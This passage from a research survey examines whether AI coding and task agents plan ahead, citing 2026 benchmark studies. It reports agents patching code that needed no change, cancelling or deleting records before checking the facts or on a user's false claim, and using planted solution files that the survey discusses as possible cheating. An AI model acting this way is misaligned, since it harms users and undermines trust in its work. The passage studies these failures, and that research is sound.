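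Unneeded edits could come from a habit of answering every bug report with a patch, or from obedience, if the agent treats the report as an order to change something. The last two prompts help to separate these explanations. According to the logs, Sonnet 4.6 identified that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of cases when told to reproduce and fix it, and in 81% when the prompt also allowed it to make no changes. Despite these similar rates, allowing no changes reduced its unneeded edits by 15 percentage points. This fits obedience better than a habit that operates regardless of what the agent has found. Extra reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini, which left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at its highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

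Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning dominated by tasks that require a change. Such training could teach a model to read every bug report as a request for a patch, so that its habit of patching would also be its way of following instructions. The prompts show that an explicit instruction overrides the tendency, but not where the tendency came from. A further test could have the user ask only whether the bug is still present. An obedient agent would just answer the question, while an agent with a strong enough habit would still patch the code.

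FixedBench tests whether agents edit code, but its logs also show whether they first reproduce the bug, a preparatory action that lets them find out whether an edit is needed. Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the bug first in 42.5% of runs when given only the bug report, 70% when the prompt asked it to, and 81.5% when the prompt also allowed it to make no changes. In the runs with only the bug report, it did so in 49.2% of those where it correctly left the code alone and 30% of those where it didn't. These figures are approximate because another language model labelled the logs, and its labels sometimes differed from those of human readers.

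Comparing runs with different instructions shows how strongly instructions affect whether an agent reproduces a bug before trying to fix it. It can't show whether this preparation depends on a later need, because an agent that has just opened a bug report doesn't yet know whether the bug exists. To test that, a researcher could vary how much the agent would learn from reproducing the bug. In one version, the user saw the bug five minutes ago, and in the other, the report is two years old.

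The researchers also ran 150 cases in which they replaced the correct fix with a faulty patch from a weaker model, so the code still needed an edit. Given the bug report alone, Sonnet 4.6 edited the code in 29.3% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 22.7%, both lower than their rates on code that was already correct. The prompt that allowed agents to leave the code unchanged reduced these rates to 18.7% and 6.4%. The agents may have been responding to code that looked already repaired. The comparison is rough because these bugs were harder, and because a faulty patch may fix the example in the report but leave other cases broken, which would make the need for an edit hard to notice.

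*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines a related question, whether newer models make unnecessary changes when they fix bugs. The study took successful patches for real bugs by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, removed one block of changes at a time and reran the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests still passed without 11% of the agents' code blocks on average, compared with about 14% for human developers, though developers did better on a stricter check. Agents fixing real bugs therefore make about the same share of unnecessary changes as people do. The study did not test whether the same models leave working code alone.

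### When a habit responds to the need

A habit can pass a need-removal test if the cue that triggers it is also how the agent learns of the need. Training may have taught agent B to open a guide after "you will write the release notes" but not after "Priya will write the release notes". Its 59-point gap would then come from recognising a phrase.

Habits can respond to much subtler cues than that. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles, played by a program that calculates probabilities exactly. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times in five. But in a fraction ν of chests the key never works and a hammer does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the chest needs the hammer is

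π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

For a kind of chest where ν is 5%, the formula gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The trained model gave the hammer probabilities of 22% and 56%. For a kind where ν is 30%, the formula gives 68% after one failure, and the model gave 67%. The model had no instructions to weigh the odds and no planning procedure. It learned from games in which the player had weighed them, and its choices varied with the risk and the evidence almost exactly as they would have under a careful calculation. A test that varies the odds would therefore not reveal that the model has no planning procedure.

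Testing a model on unfamiliar cases may not reveal a habit either. In a further experiment, the researchers made the useful switch rare in the training games and then used reinforcement learning. The model learned to switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle in 138 of 210 training runs, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general rule, to try the other tool when the usual one fails, and applied it to that obstacle too.

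An agent could run `marl tally` first simply because setup commands usually come first. The best answer to this objection is to invent a dependency that such general rules get wrong. The researcher can write a second version of the documentation in which `marl seal` still reads the saved count but prints it as the length of the finished program, so the agent has to run `marl tally` after its last edit. The two versions differ by a few words and use the same command names. An agent that always runs setup commands first will fail the second version, and one that always runs `marl` commands at the end will fail the first. An agent that usually gets both right, across many invented programs with different requirements, must be using what the documentation implies about the later step.

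It could still be doing so without looking ahead in the strict sense. Training might have produced a very general rule, such as finding what a later command reads and making sure it exists in the right form by then. A network could apply that rule to a new document much as it applies grammar to a new sentence, without estimating what would follow from each possible action. All five changes to a task compare only choices, so they can rule out narrow rules but can't distinguish lookahead from a rule general enough to produce the same choices.

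Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that runs `marl tally` at the wrong time may have acted from habit or may have thought ahead but misunderstood the documentation.

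## Gathering information before it is needed

Agents prepare most visibly by gathering information. They list a folder, search the code or open a file before acting on what they find. Several studies measure how much of this agents do early in a run, but far fewer check whether the agents later used the information.

### How much agents explore at the start

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* sorts 126 combinations of model and harness into five groups by the shape of their runs on SWE-bench Verified. One measure is the share of an agent's exploration (reads, searches and folder listings) that falls in the first quarter of the run. An agent that explored at a steady rate would score 25%.

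| Group | Combinations | Median steps | Exploration in the first quarter | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, exploratory | 24 | 44 | 18% | 42.1% |
| Moderate, iterative | 21 | 37 | 42% | 57.6% |
| Broad, diverse | 48 | 40 | 34% | 49.8% |
| Short, linear | 8 | 10 | 32% | 42.1% |
| Short, explores first | 25 | 14 | 96% | 46.3% |

Most of these agents look things up as they go. Only the last group does nearly all its exploring at the start, meaning the first three or four steps of a 14-step run. The largest group scores 34%, not far above what a steady rate of exploring would give, and the agents with the longest runs explore less at the start than later.

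The harness strongly influences how agents spend their steps. Claude Sonnet 4 ran in eight of the harnesses, and the choice of harness typically accounted for 78% of the variation in its mix of actions. Some harnesses fix the order of steps. Agentless, for example, makes the model narrow its search from file to function to line before it writes a patch, so the early search in its logs is not evidence of the model's foresight.

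The researchers also tested whether runs in which the agent explored before its first edit succeeded more often. They could calculate this for only 40 of the 126 combinations, mainly because most of the others had too little variation between runs, presumably because the agent explored first in nearly all of them. Exploring first was associated with more success in 26 of the 40 combinations and less success in 12.

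### Waiting longer before the first edit

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, measured when 19 coding agents made their first edit across 9,374 runs on the same 500 tasks. Agents that waited longer tended to solve more tasks (correlation 0.68). An agent with Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, typically started editing immediately and solved 15.1% of tasks. An agent with Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit at step 9.4 on average, and both agents that used this model solved more than 78%. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study.

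The correlation is across different agents, and a stronger model may read for longer and also write better code for other reasons. The result is less clear when runs of the same agent are compared. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, successful runs devoted a smaller share of their steps to exploration in 61 combinations and a larger share in 44. However, an agent may explore more when a task is hard, which would hide any benefit of exploring.

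The timing of each agent's first edit hardly changed from task to task, and this result is more useful for judging planning. Mehtiyev and Assunção plotted the timing against the number of lines in the official fix for six of the agents. Whether the fix was large or small, the agent with Claude 3 Opus edited immediately, and the agent that combined OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 waited until about step 9.5. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents follow a fixed strategy whatever the task demands.

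This fits a habit better than planning ahead, but the length of a fix is a poor guide to how much reading it needs, and the agent can't see the fix in advance. Twelve tasks that no agent solved needed changes to ten lines or fewer in a single file. The strongest agents found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten, but they mostly repaired a symptom instead of the cause. In one task, a chart's resolution doubled every time a program saved and reloaded it. The best agent took 61 steps and changed four files that control how charts appear on screen, while the official fix added three lines to the code that saves them. To plan its reading, an agent would have needed to judge how the parts of the program were connected, which the length of the fix doesn't measure.

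Instructions could also explain the uniform timing. SWE-agent's prompt lists reading the relevant code as the first step and editing as the third. OpenHands's prompt is 16 times as long and lays out an eight-phase workflow. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved almost identically in the two harnesses. It may have been following both prompts, or it may have read the code first even without them.

### Why early reading is weak evidence of lookahead

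People and agents normally read code before editing it, because they can't sensibly change code they haven't seen. An agent can do this out of habit alone.

The measures also count every early read equally, no matter how much later the agent uses the information. Suppose an agent in the largest group takes 40 steps, 20 of which are exploration. About seven of those 20 fall in the first quarter of the run. Some will lead straight to the next step and some will lead nowhere, so at most seven, and possibly none, were preparation for something much later. An agent that began by opening ten files at random and never explored again would get a perfect score for early exploration.

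It's easier to show that an agent used information it gathered when the task is impossible without that information. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built 105 software repair tasks in *CUA-SWE* and gave agents either the code alone or the code plus the running program, which they could see in screenshots and operate with a mouse and keyboard. In 42 tasks, the instructions and code contain everything the agent needs. In the other 63, the agent also needs information from elsewhere, nearly always something that only the running program shows, such as a drawing. The table gives average success rates for eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

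| Type of software | Where the requirements are | Code only | Code and running program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Instructions and code | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Web | Other material | 8.9% | 50.9% |
| Games | Instructions and code | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Games | Other material | 2.8% | 26.4% |
| Server operations | Other material | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Mobile | Other material | 0.6% | 39.4% |

An agent that solved one of the tasks with other material had almost certainly looked at that material and used it in a later edit. In one mobile task, GPT-6 Astra examined drawings of a set of gears, worked out all 23 connections between the gears and wrote them into the code. GPT-5.6 Sol misread two of the assemblies, so its gears turned incorrectly.

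A success of this kind shows that the information was useful, but not that the agent looked because it foresaw the need. It may look only after an edit has failed. In a web task about resizing nested objects, GPT-6 Astra fixed the resizing, dragged an object outside its frame as a check, saw that the object was no longer selected, and fixed that too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fixed only the resizing, so GPT-6 Astra did better by checking after its edit.

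### Planting the answer where the agent will see it

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether agents use what they find. It placed a complete, correct solution in the environment of each task in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and in SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email in simulated apps, it was an extra command, described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

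The researchers ran each model ten times per task. They counted the solution as seen if any command's output revealed that it existed, and as used if the agent issued any command that named it, even just to read it. The version of Command A Reasoning in the table had extra training on tasks similar to Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw / used | SWE-bench Verified: saw / used | AppWorld: saw / used |
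|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The planted solutions therefore improved results only modestly. For gpt-oss-120b, the success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-bench Verified and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

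More reasoning made agents more likely to use what they saw. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11.1% of runs at low reasoning effort, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. It also saw the solution more often at higher effort, but this explains only part of the rise, because it used the solution after 18% of sightings at low effort and 46% at high. On AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every level.

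Extra tools had the opposite effect. When Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file editor as well as a command line, its use of the solution on SWE-bench Verified fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one harness and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another, although it solved more tasks with the editor. Agents that used the solution did so at a median of step 15 without the editor and step 18 with it, so the editor seems to have stopped agents from investigating rather than delayed them. They suggest that a familiar tool triggers a learned pattern of use. The effect also appeared in a version of Command A Reasoning whose extra training had never included the editor, so they trace the pattern to earlier training.

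Narrow training reduced curiosity too. The researchers trained one version of Command A Reasoning only on AppWorld tasks and another on the broader range of command-line tasks, for about 20,000 steps each. The AppWorld specialist solved more AppWorld tasks on a single attempt (44.2% compared with 34.5%), but the broadly trained version solved slightly more after ten attempts per task. The specialist also used the planted solution less often, in 3.7% of runs compared with 6.3%. Narrow training may have strengthened one routine and made the model less likely to try anything else. But training on similar tasks didn't always have this effect. A version trained on bug fixes used the planted solutions on SWE-bench Verified in 21.5% of runs, more than the version trained on command-line tasks.

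### Routine, caution or a sense of cheating

An agent might ignore a planted solution because it is following a fixed routine, suspects a trap, or thinks using the answer would be cheating. Only the first reason would be evidence against planning ahead. An agent that leaves the solution alone out of caution or principle may have thought carefully about what would happen if it used it.

To test for caution, Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify what agents wrote in the three steps after each sighting of the solution, in runs where the agents didn't use it. They checked 50 classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in all of them. GLM-4.7 found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, for either of the two models examined. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 96.8% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, it never mentioned the solution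 in 50.0%, mentioned it without planning to look at it in 44.6%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 4.9%.

The classifier had no category for agents that avoided the file because using it would be cheating. An agent that wrote that using the file would be unfair would probably have been grouped with those that preferred their own approach, which were rare everywhere. In some of the runs that mentioned the file and moved on, the agent could still have thought using it was unfair without saying so. If training had penalised a model for exploiting leaked answers, the model could also have learned a habit of passing over such files without comment.

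The file's name helps to separate these explanations. In one version of the Terminal-Bench experiment, the solution was in a file called `README.md`. Agents couldn't tell from that name that the file held the solution, so neither suspicion nor principle gave them a reason to leave it closed. The prompt also told them to investigate every file they discovered. Yet gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5% of runs, almost the same as the 37.1% when the file was called `solution.sh`.

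Agents also used the answer more often when something drew their attention to it. When a message at the moment of discovery asked gpt-oss-120b whether anything it had observed was relevant to the task, use rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. Use rose to 95% when the prompt told it to run the file. A fixed routine therefore best explains most of these runs.

An agent that follows a routine may still have looked ahead. If it had made a good plan at the start and stuck to it, it would also pass over the file, just as the agents in FixedBench patched code that was already correct. The experiment shows that these agents rarely change course after finding something unexpected, so an early folder listing in their logs is poor evidence that they were gathering information for a plan. All three models are weaker than the current leading ones, and the effect of reasoning effort suggests that stronger models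 might notice more.

### Establishing the facts before acting

Researchers can specify which facts an agent should check before it does something with real consequences. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 656 simulated cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, the agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Reading the amount of a different charge doesn't count, even if the two amounts are the same. The agent doesn't see these requirements, so it has to infer what to check from the task and its tools.

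The researchers tested five models, each in its developer's own harness and in a shared one. The table covers 131 cases that call for one action and 175 that call for investigating and then doing nothing. Each cell shows the rate in the developer's harness first, then in the shared one.

| Model | Acted before establishing the facts | Stopped before finishing the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.8% / 43.2% | 34.9% / 37.1% |
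| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.8% / 50.4% | 29.7% / 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.9% / 39.1% | 35.4% / 25.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.3% / 37.0% | 21.7% / 28.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.9% / 46.3% | 62.9% / 49.1% |

The first column counts only runs in which the agent tried to act. Preparation was the weak point, since even the best agents acted too early in more than a third of these runs. When an agent did establish the facts first, it carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations.

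This happened even though the models could judge whether an action was justified. In separate cases that only asked them to allow, block or postpone a given action, they answered correctly 78 to 98% of the time. Lin and colleagues also gave three of the agents the same single-action cases in both forms. The agents got at least 95% right when they only had to judge the action, but no more than 52% when they had to find the facts themselves.

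Looking something up didn't guarantee that the agent took the result into account. In a further experiment on 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable to DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen agents. This made the agents 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, so their behaviour depended partly on what they found. But they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted anyway, it queried the tool that should have returned the missing record. Adding irrelevant records made agents run about one more query each but had no clear effect on whether they acted.

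In many of these runs, the agent would have taken the risky step whatever the source it consulted returned. The log would still look like evidence of careful preparation, because it would show the agent consulting the right source first.

### Opening the other record before cancelling

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower kind of checking. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the cancellation is permanent. The search reports two matches but returns only one reservation. The agent can open the other reservation, ask the user which one they mean, or cancel the one it has already found.

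Thirty-six earlier models were often careless. On average, they completed such actions in 80% of runs when only one record matched and in 54% when the search count included a second match. Listing both records reduced this to 20%. Most of these models opened the second record in fewer than half of their runs. They rarely completed the action after opening it, but did so in about three quarters of runs when they left it unopened. However, agents that check may be more careful anyway.

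Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested in October 2026, instead opened the second record every time the search count included one, and then never went ahead without asking. When there was only one match, they acted in 96 to 100% of runs, so they weren't just reluctant to cancel. Raising the reasoning effort had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort.

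The researchers also tested requests with a false assumption about records that depend on the one in question. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete a folder and say it's empty, when the search shows that it contains one item. The three newest models opened the dependent records in most runs and never deleted anything on a false claim. The 27 earlier models went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the folder's contents and in 28% when the user wrongly said it was empty. They also opened the dependent records about three times as often when the user made the false claim, which seems to have given them something specific to check.

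These results are closer to a need-removal test than most measures of early reading are, because the request stays the same while the number of matching records changes whether a further check is worthwhile. But a count of two also signals that there is a record the agent hasn't opened, and the agent could respond to that signal out of habit.

The researchers therefore varied how clearly the search signalled that more records might exist. This table shows how often agents went ahead with the action when two records matched.

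| What the agent could see | Earlier models, average | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record; the tool's description says it returns only the first match | 84% | 38–81% |
| One record, with a note in the result that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The tool's description and the note in the result give nearly the same warning. An agent that worked through the risk of an irreversible mistake should respond to both, but the newest models were much more likely to go ahead when the warning was only in the description. This suggests they rely partly on a prominent cue at the right moment. Their response to the note is still better evidence of foresight than their response to the count, because the note doesn't identify a particular record, so the models have to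 realise for themselves that they should ask.

Even a careful agent can make a mistake when it sees no sign of a problem. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated online shop whose lookup tool returns only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, two of the newest models changed the wrong person's account in about one conversation in five, even though they had looked up the customer first.

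## Setting up the conditions for later steps

The newest models in the reservation test opened the second record before cancelling anything, which gave them information without changing anything. Other preparatory actions change the environment so that a later step becomes possible or easier. Examples include installing a test runner, writing a test before fixing a bug, and buying a machine early in a business game.

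A precondition of an action is something that must be true for the action to work. For example, a robot arm can pick up a ball only if its gripper is empty, so an arm holding something else must first take the preparatory step of putting it down.

Preparation is harder to study when it makes a later step easier but isn't required for it. For example, a business that never invests can still trade, so the log has no error message at the point where an investment would have helped.

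### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent that writes a small test program before it changes the code can run it afterward to see whether the change worked. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, measured how often agents write such files in 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a command line. Its standard prompt suggests testing edge cases, meaning unusual inputs, but lets the model decide whether and how to test. Six models, most of which have since been replaced by newer ones, each attempted the 500 tasks with this prompt.

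| Model | Tasks solved | Wrote a test file | On solved tasks | On unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 92.3% | 82.5% |

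The rates differ by up to 96 points between models, but by no more than 10 points between the tasks a model solved and those it didn't. Unsolved tasks are presumably harder on average, so task difficulty seems to have little effect on whether a model writes tests.

The other 2,000 runs repeated the same tasks with four of the models and a changed prompt. The researchers told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write new test files or scripts, and deleted the suggestion about edge cases from the prompt for those two models. The fourth column of the table leaves out tasks on which the model had already behaved as the new prompt required when it was given the old one.

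| Model | Instruction | Started or stopped writing tests, all tasks | Same, where it could change | Tasks solved before / after | Text sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 95.5% | 359 / 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 96.8% | 371 / 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 69.7% | 317 / 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 84.4% | 300 / 291 | −32.9% |

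Gemini 3 Pro changed on fewer tasks than the other models only because it had already written tests on 62% of the tasks. The models solved between 0 and 13 fewer tasks out of 500, and none of these differences was statistically significant. However, these results don't rule out real harm. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

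GPT-5.2's total did not change because it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. But each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and some results change between attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's result changed on 19 of the 305 tasks where it wrote test files under both prompts.

All six models received the same suggestion about edge cases, so it can't explain why GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 12 tasks and MiniMax M2 on 493. Writing test files therefore looks like a style particular to each model, which an instruction can easily change. The difference probably comes from training. Writing tests on nearly every task fits a learned habit, but a model that reasoned each time that a test was worth the small effort would do the same.

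The study doesn't show how many of these test files were preparation for a later step, because agents can write them for other reasons. The five models that wrote many test files used more statements that display a value than statements that check one. On solved tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 display statements and 5 checks. Agents often seem to use these files to find out what the program does, much as they might by opening a source file.

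Many of the files also probably came after the fix. On solved tasks, agents wrote their first test file 41% of the way through the run on average, and last wrote or rewrote one at 78%. Chen and colleagues recorded only these positions, so a file written mid-run could have come before or after the agent changed the code. They also counted only new Python files with names that mark them as tests. GPT-5.2 may have run the project's own tests or typed short checks into the command line, which the count would miss.

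Even a test written before the fix can have a short payoff lag. An agent often runs a new test immediately to reproduce the bug, as some did in FixedBench, so the first use comes one step later. An analyst who records only that use will miss the run after the edit, which justifies writing the test before the fix. A need-removal test would help. The researcher could give an agent the same bug report in two copies of a project, one of which already contains a failing test for that bug, and mention the existing test in the request for that copy. An agent that writes tests to check its fix has little reason to write another there.

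### Cleaning the soap before putting it away

In *Role-Agent*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on ALFWorld, the simulated household. After each failed run, the same model reads the log and classifies the mistake, and the training then returns to tasks on which it made similar mistakes. One of the 11 types of mistake is a missing precondition. In their example, the agent has to put a clean bar of soap on a toilet paper holder. It finds the soap and tries to put it on the holder, and only then turns to cleaning it. It runs out of steps before finishing.

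Cleaning isn't strictly a precondition for putting an object down, because ALFWorld lets an agent put down a dirty one. As in the knife task, cleaning is direct progress on the task. The agent did the necessary steps in the wrong order and had to make an extra trip.

Comparing two kinds of task gives a rough upper limit on how much such mistakes matter. Both require the agent to find an object and put it somewhere, but one also requires cleaning the object.

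| Model | Success without cleaning | Success with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 33.4% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, after Role-Agent training | 98.3% | 98.5% |

With the cleaning requirement, GPT-4o dropped 44 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 31. Both are much older than the current leading models. Forgotten cleaning accounts for only part of the drop, because cleaning also adds steps where other things can go wrong. Wang and colleagues single out repeated searching and choosing the wrong place as common mistakes.

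Training removed the gap for the small model, which practised the same kinds of task it was later tested on. The model could have learned a habit of going to the sink whenever a request includes the word "clean". It could also have learned to look ahead, because the training rewarded it for predicting what it would observe over the next few steps. But it made each prediction after choosing its action, so the prediction couldn't guide that choice. The reward for predicting also contributed little. Without it, an even smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, succeeded on 88.0% of all ALFWorld tasks instead of 90.9%. An older training method with no predictions brought that model to 94.8% on the cleaning tasks, compared with 95.0% for Role-Agent. The model could therefore learn to clean objects before putting them away without being rewarded for predicting.

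An agent can also destroy a precondition by accident. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that puts an object in an easily reached compartment, the only space that would fit a larger object. The placement succeeds, so the feedback at that step is positive, and the problem appears only when the robot picks up the larger object. Their system therefore has a model re-evaluate earlier actions once their effects are visible. Someone reading the log also has to re-evaluate earlier steps, because a failure may appear long after the step that caused it.

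### Plans checked against formal rules

In household simulations, someone has to judge whether a failure came from a missed precondition. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for judgement by using a hidden set of formal rules to determine which actions were possible at each moment. Its 50 tasks were described in plain language and involved stacking blocks, moving balls with two grippers, delivering packages by truck and plane, assigning traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. Forty tasks had a solution, with the shortest solutions ranging from 2 to 63 actions, and the other ten were impossible.

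In formal planning, a plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T, where each action a_t turns the state s_{t−1} into s_t. A plan works only if the preconditions of every a_t hold in s_{t−1} and the last state, s_T, meets the goal. Some conditions change along the way. For example, discharging a patient leaves the bed dirty, which affects how later actions can use that bed.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, choosing older models that do not reason at length before answering. In one setting, the model wrote a complete plan before any action took place. In the other, it chose one action at a time, could ask for the current state at any time, and failed the task as soon as it tried an impossible action.

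| | Complete plan first | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at all 50 tasks | 1,200 | 600 |
| Attempts at solvable tasks with an unmet precondition | 46–64%, depending on the prompt | 66–68%, depending on the agent design |
| Share of failures on solvable tasks with an unmet precondition | 89% | 84% |
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o had the best success rate in both settings. In the second setting, an agent could have retrieved the task description, written a full plan and carried it out within the step limit, so the setting was no harder in principle. Yet with the simplest prompt in each setting, all four models did worse when they chose one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents commit to actions before they have a complete plan and rely on beliefs about the current state that they rarely check. The instructions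 advised the agents to look up the state when unsure, but the agents did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

These error rates don't measure missing preparation exactly. An agent that tries to pick up a ball with a full gripper may have forgotten to empty the gripper, or it may have wrongly believed the gripper was empty. Ending a run at the first impossible action was also stricter than most real work, where an agent that tries to run tests without a test runner gets an error message and can install one.

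Explicit search didn't help much either. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several ways to continue a plan, scores them and keeps the best. For three of the four models, this method solved fewer tasks than a plain request, and it used about 22 times as much text. It relied only on the model's own guesses about what each action would do, whereas the two-step lookahead that did well on knowledge graphs could follow the graph's real links.

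The impossible tasks test foresight differently, because no preparation can help with them. In one, the grippers start out neither free nor holding a ball, so the robot can never pick up a ball. An agent that worked through the consequences would notice this, and the prompt explained how to report that a task was impossible. The models did so in 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks, and at least 13 of those 32 were at this task. They wrongly reported a solvable task as impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, so they rarely called any task impossible.

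### Early investment in simulated businesses

Investment lowers the cost of later steps or raises what they earn. Suppose a machine costs 6 and earns 2 in every later round of a six-round game. An agent that buys it in round 1 earns 10 from it, while one that buys it in round 4 earns only 4, less than the machine cost. An agent that chooses by immediate reward never buys it.

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) tests language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 (both since replaced), on a version of the board game Sidereal Confluence. Players trade resources, turn them into more valuable ones and bid in sealed auctions for assets that keep producing. They are scored only on the value of their holdings at the end. The paper describes a typical log in which every turn is defensible. The agent conserves resources, keeps a balanced stock and avoids impossible moves. But it acquires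 productive assets too late for their output to build up, and enters the final rounds with little to turn into points.

This is a single example of a failure to invest, and Feng and colleagues don't estimate how common such failures are. Shortsightedness isn't the only possible cause, because agents in their logs also misjudged prices. In one trade, GPT-4o mini gave three units of a resource, each listed at a value of 1, for a single ship worth 1. Players bid for productive assets with ships, so an agent that overpays for ships may invest late because it has run short of resources.

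*YC-Bench* has agents run a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000. The agent accepts jobs from clients, assigns employees to them and pays a payroll that grows with every finished job. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on it three times each. Five models made a profit on average, but only Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, which all now have successors, consistently ended above their starting capital.

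Early choices matter in this game because each finished job builds trust with the client, and full trust halves the work on that client's later jobs. The best models concentrated on one or two clients within about the first two months. Others spread their work across many clients and never gained much from trust. Finishing a job also earns money immediately, so only the choice of client can count as preparation. Even then, an agent might keep choosing the same client only because it pays well.

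The agents could also prepare by writing notes. The harness keeps only the last 20 turns in the prompt, along with a notepad that the agent can edit. About a third of the clients increase the workload after the agent accepts a job, so the agent misses the deadline and pays a penalty. A note naming such a client can prevent a loss months later. The system prompt tells agents to use the notepad, so note-taking is partly a prompted routine. This table shows two kinds of careful behaviour in the five models for which He and colleagues give the most detail.

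| Model | Average final funds | Notes per 100 turns | Job inspections per accepted job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,270,000 | 5.6 | 1.10 |
| GLM-5 | $1,210,000 | 2.7 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 4.6 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

He et al. found that notepad use was the strongest predictor of success across their 12 models. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took far more notes and inspected more jobs than Gemini 3 Flash, yet ended with about a quarter as much money. In one run, Sonnet correctly worked out at turn 7 how to tell whether its staff could finish a job in time, and wrote down a rule to take one job at a time. Although these notes looked like preparation, Sonnet didn't use them in its next decision, accepting four jobs at turn 8 without inspecting any.

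### A rule that invests without looking ahead

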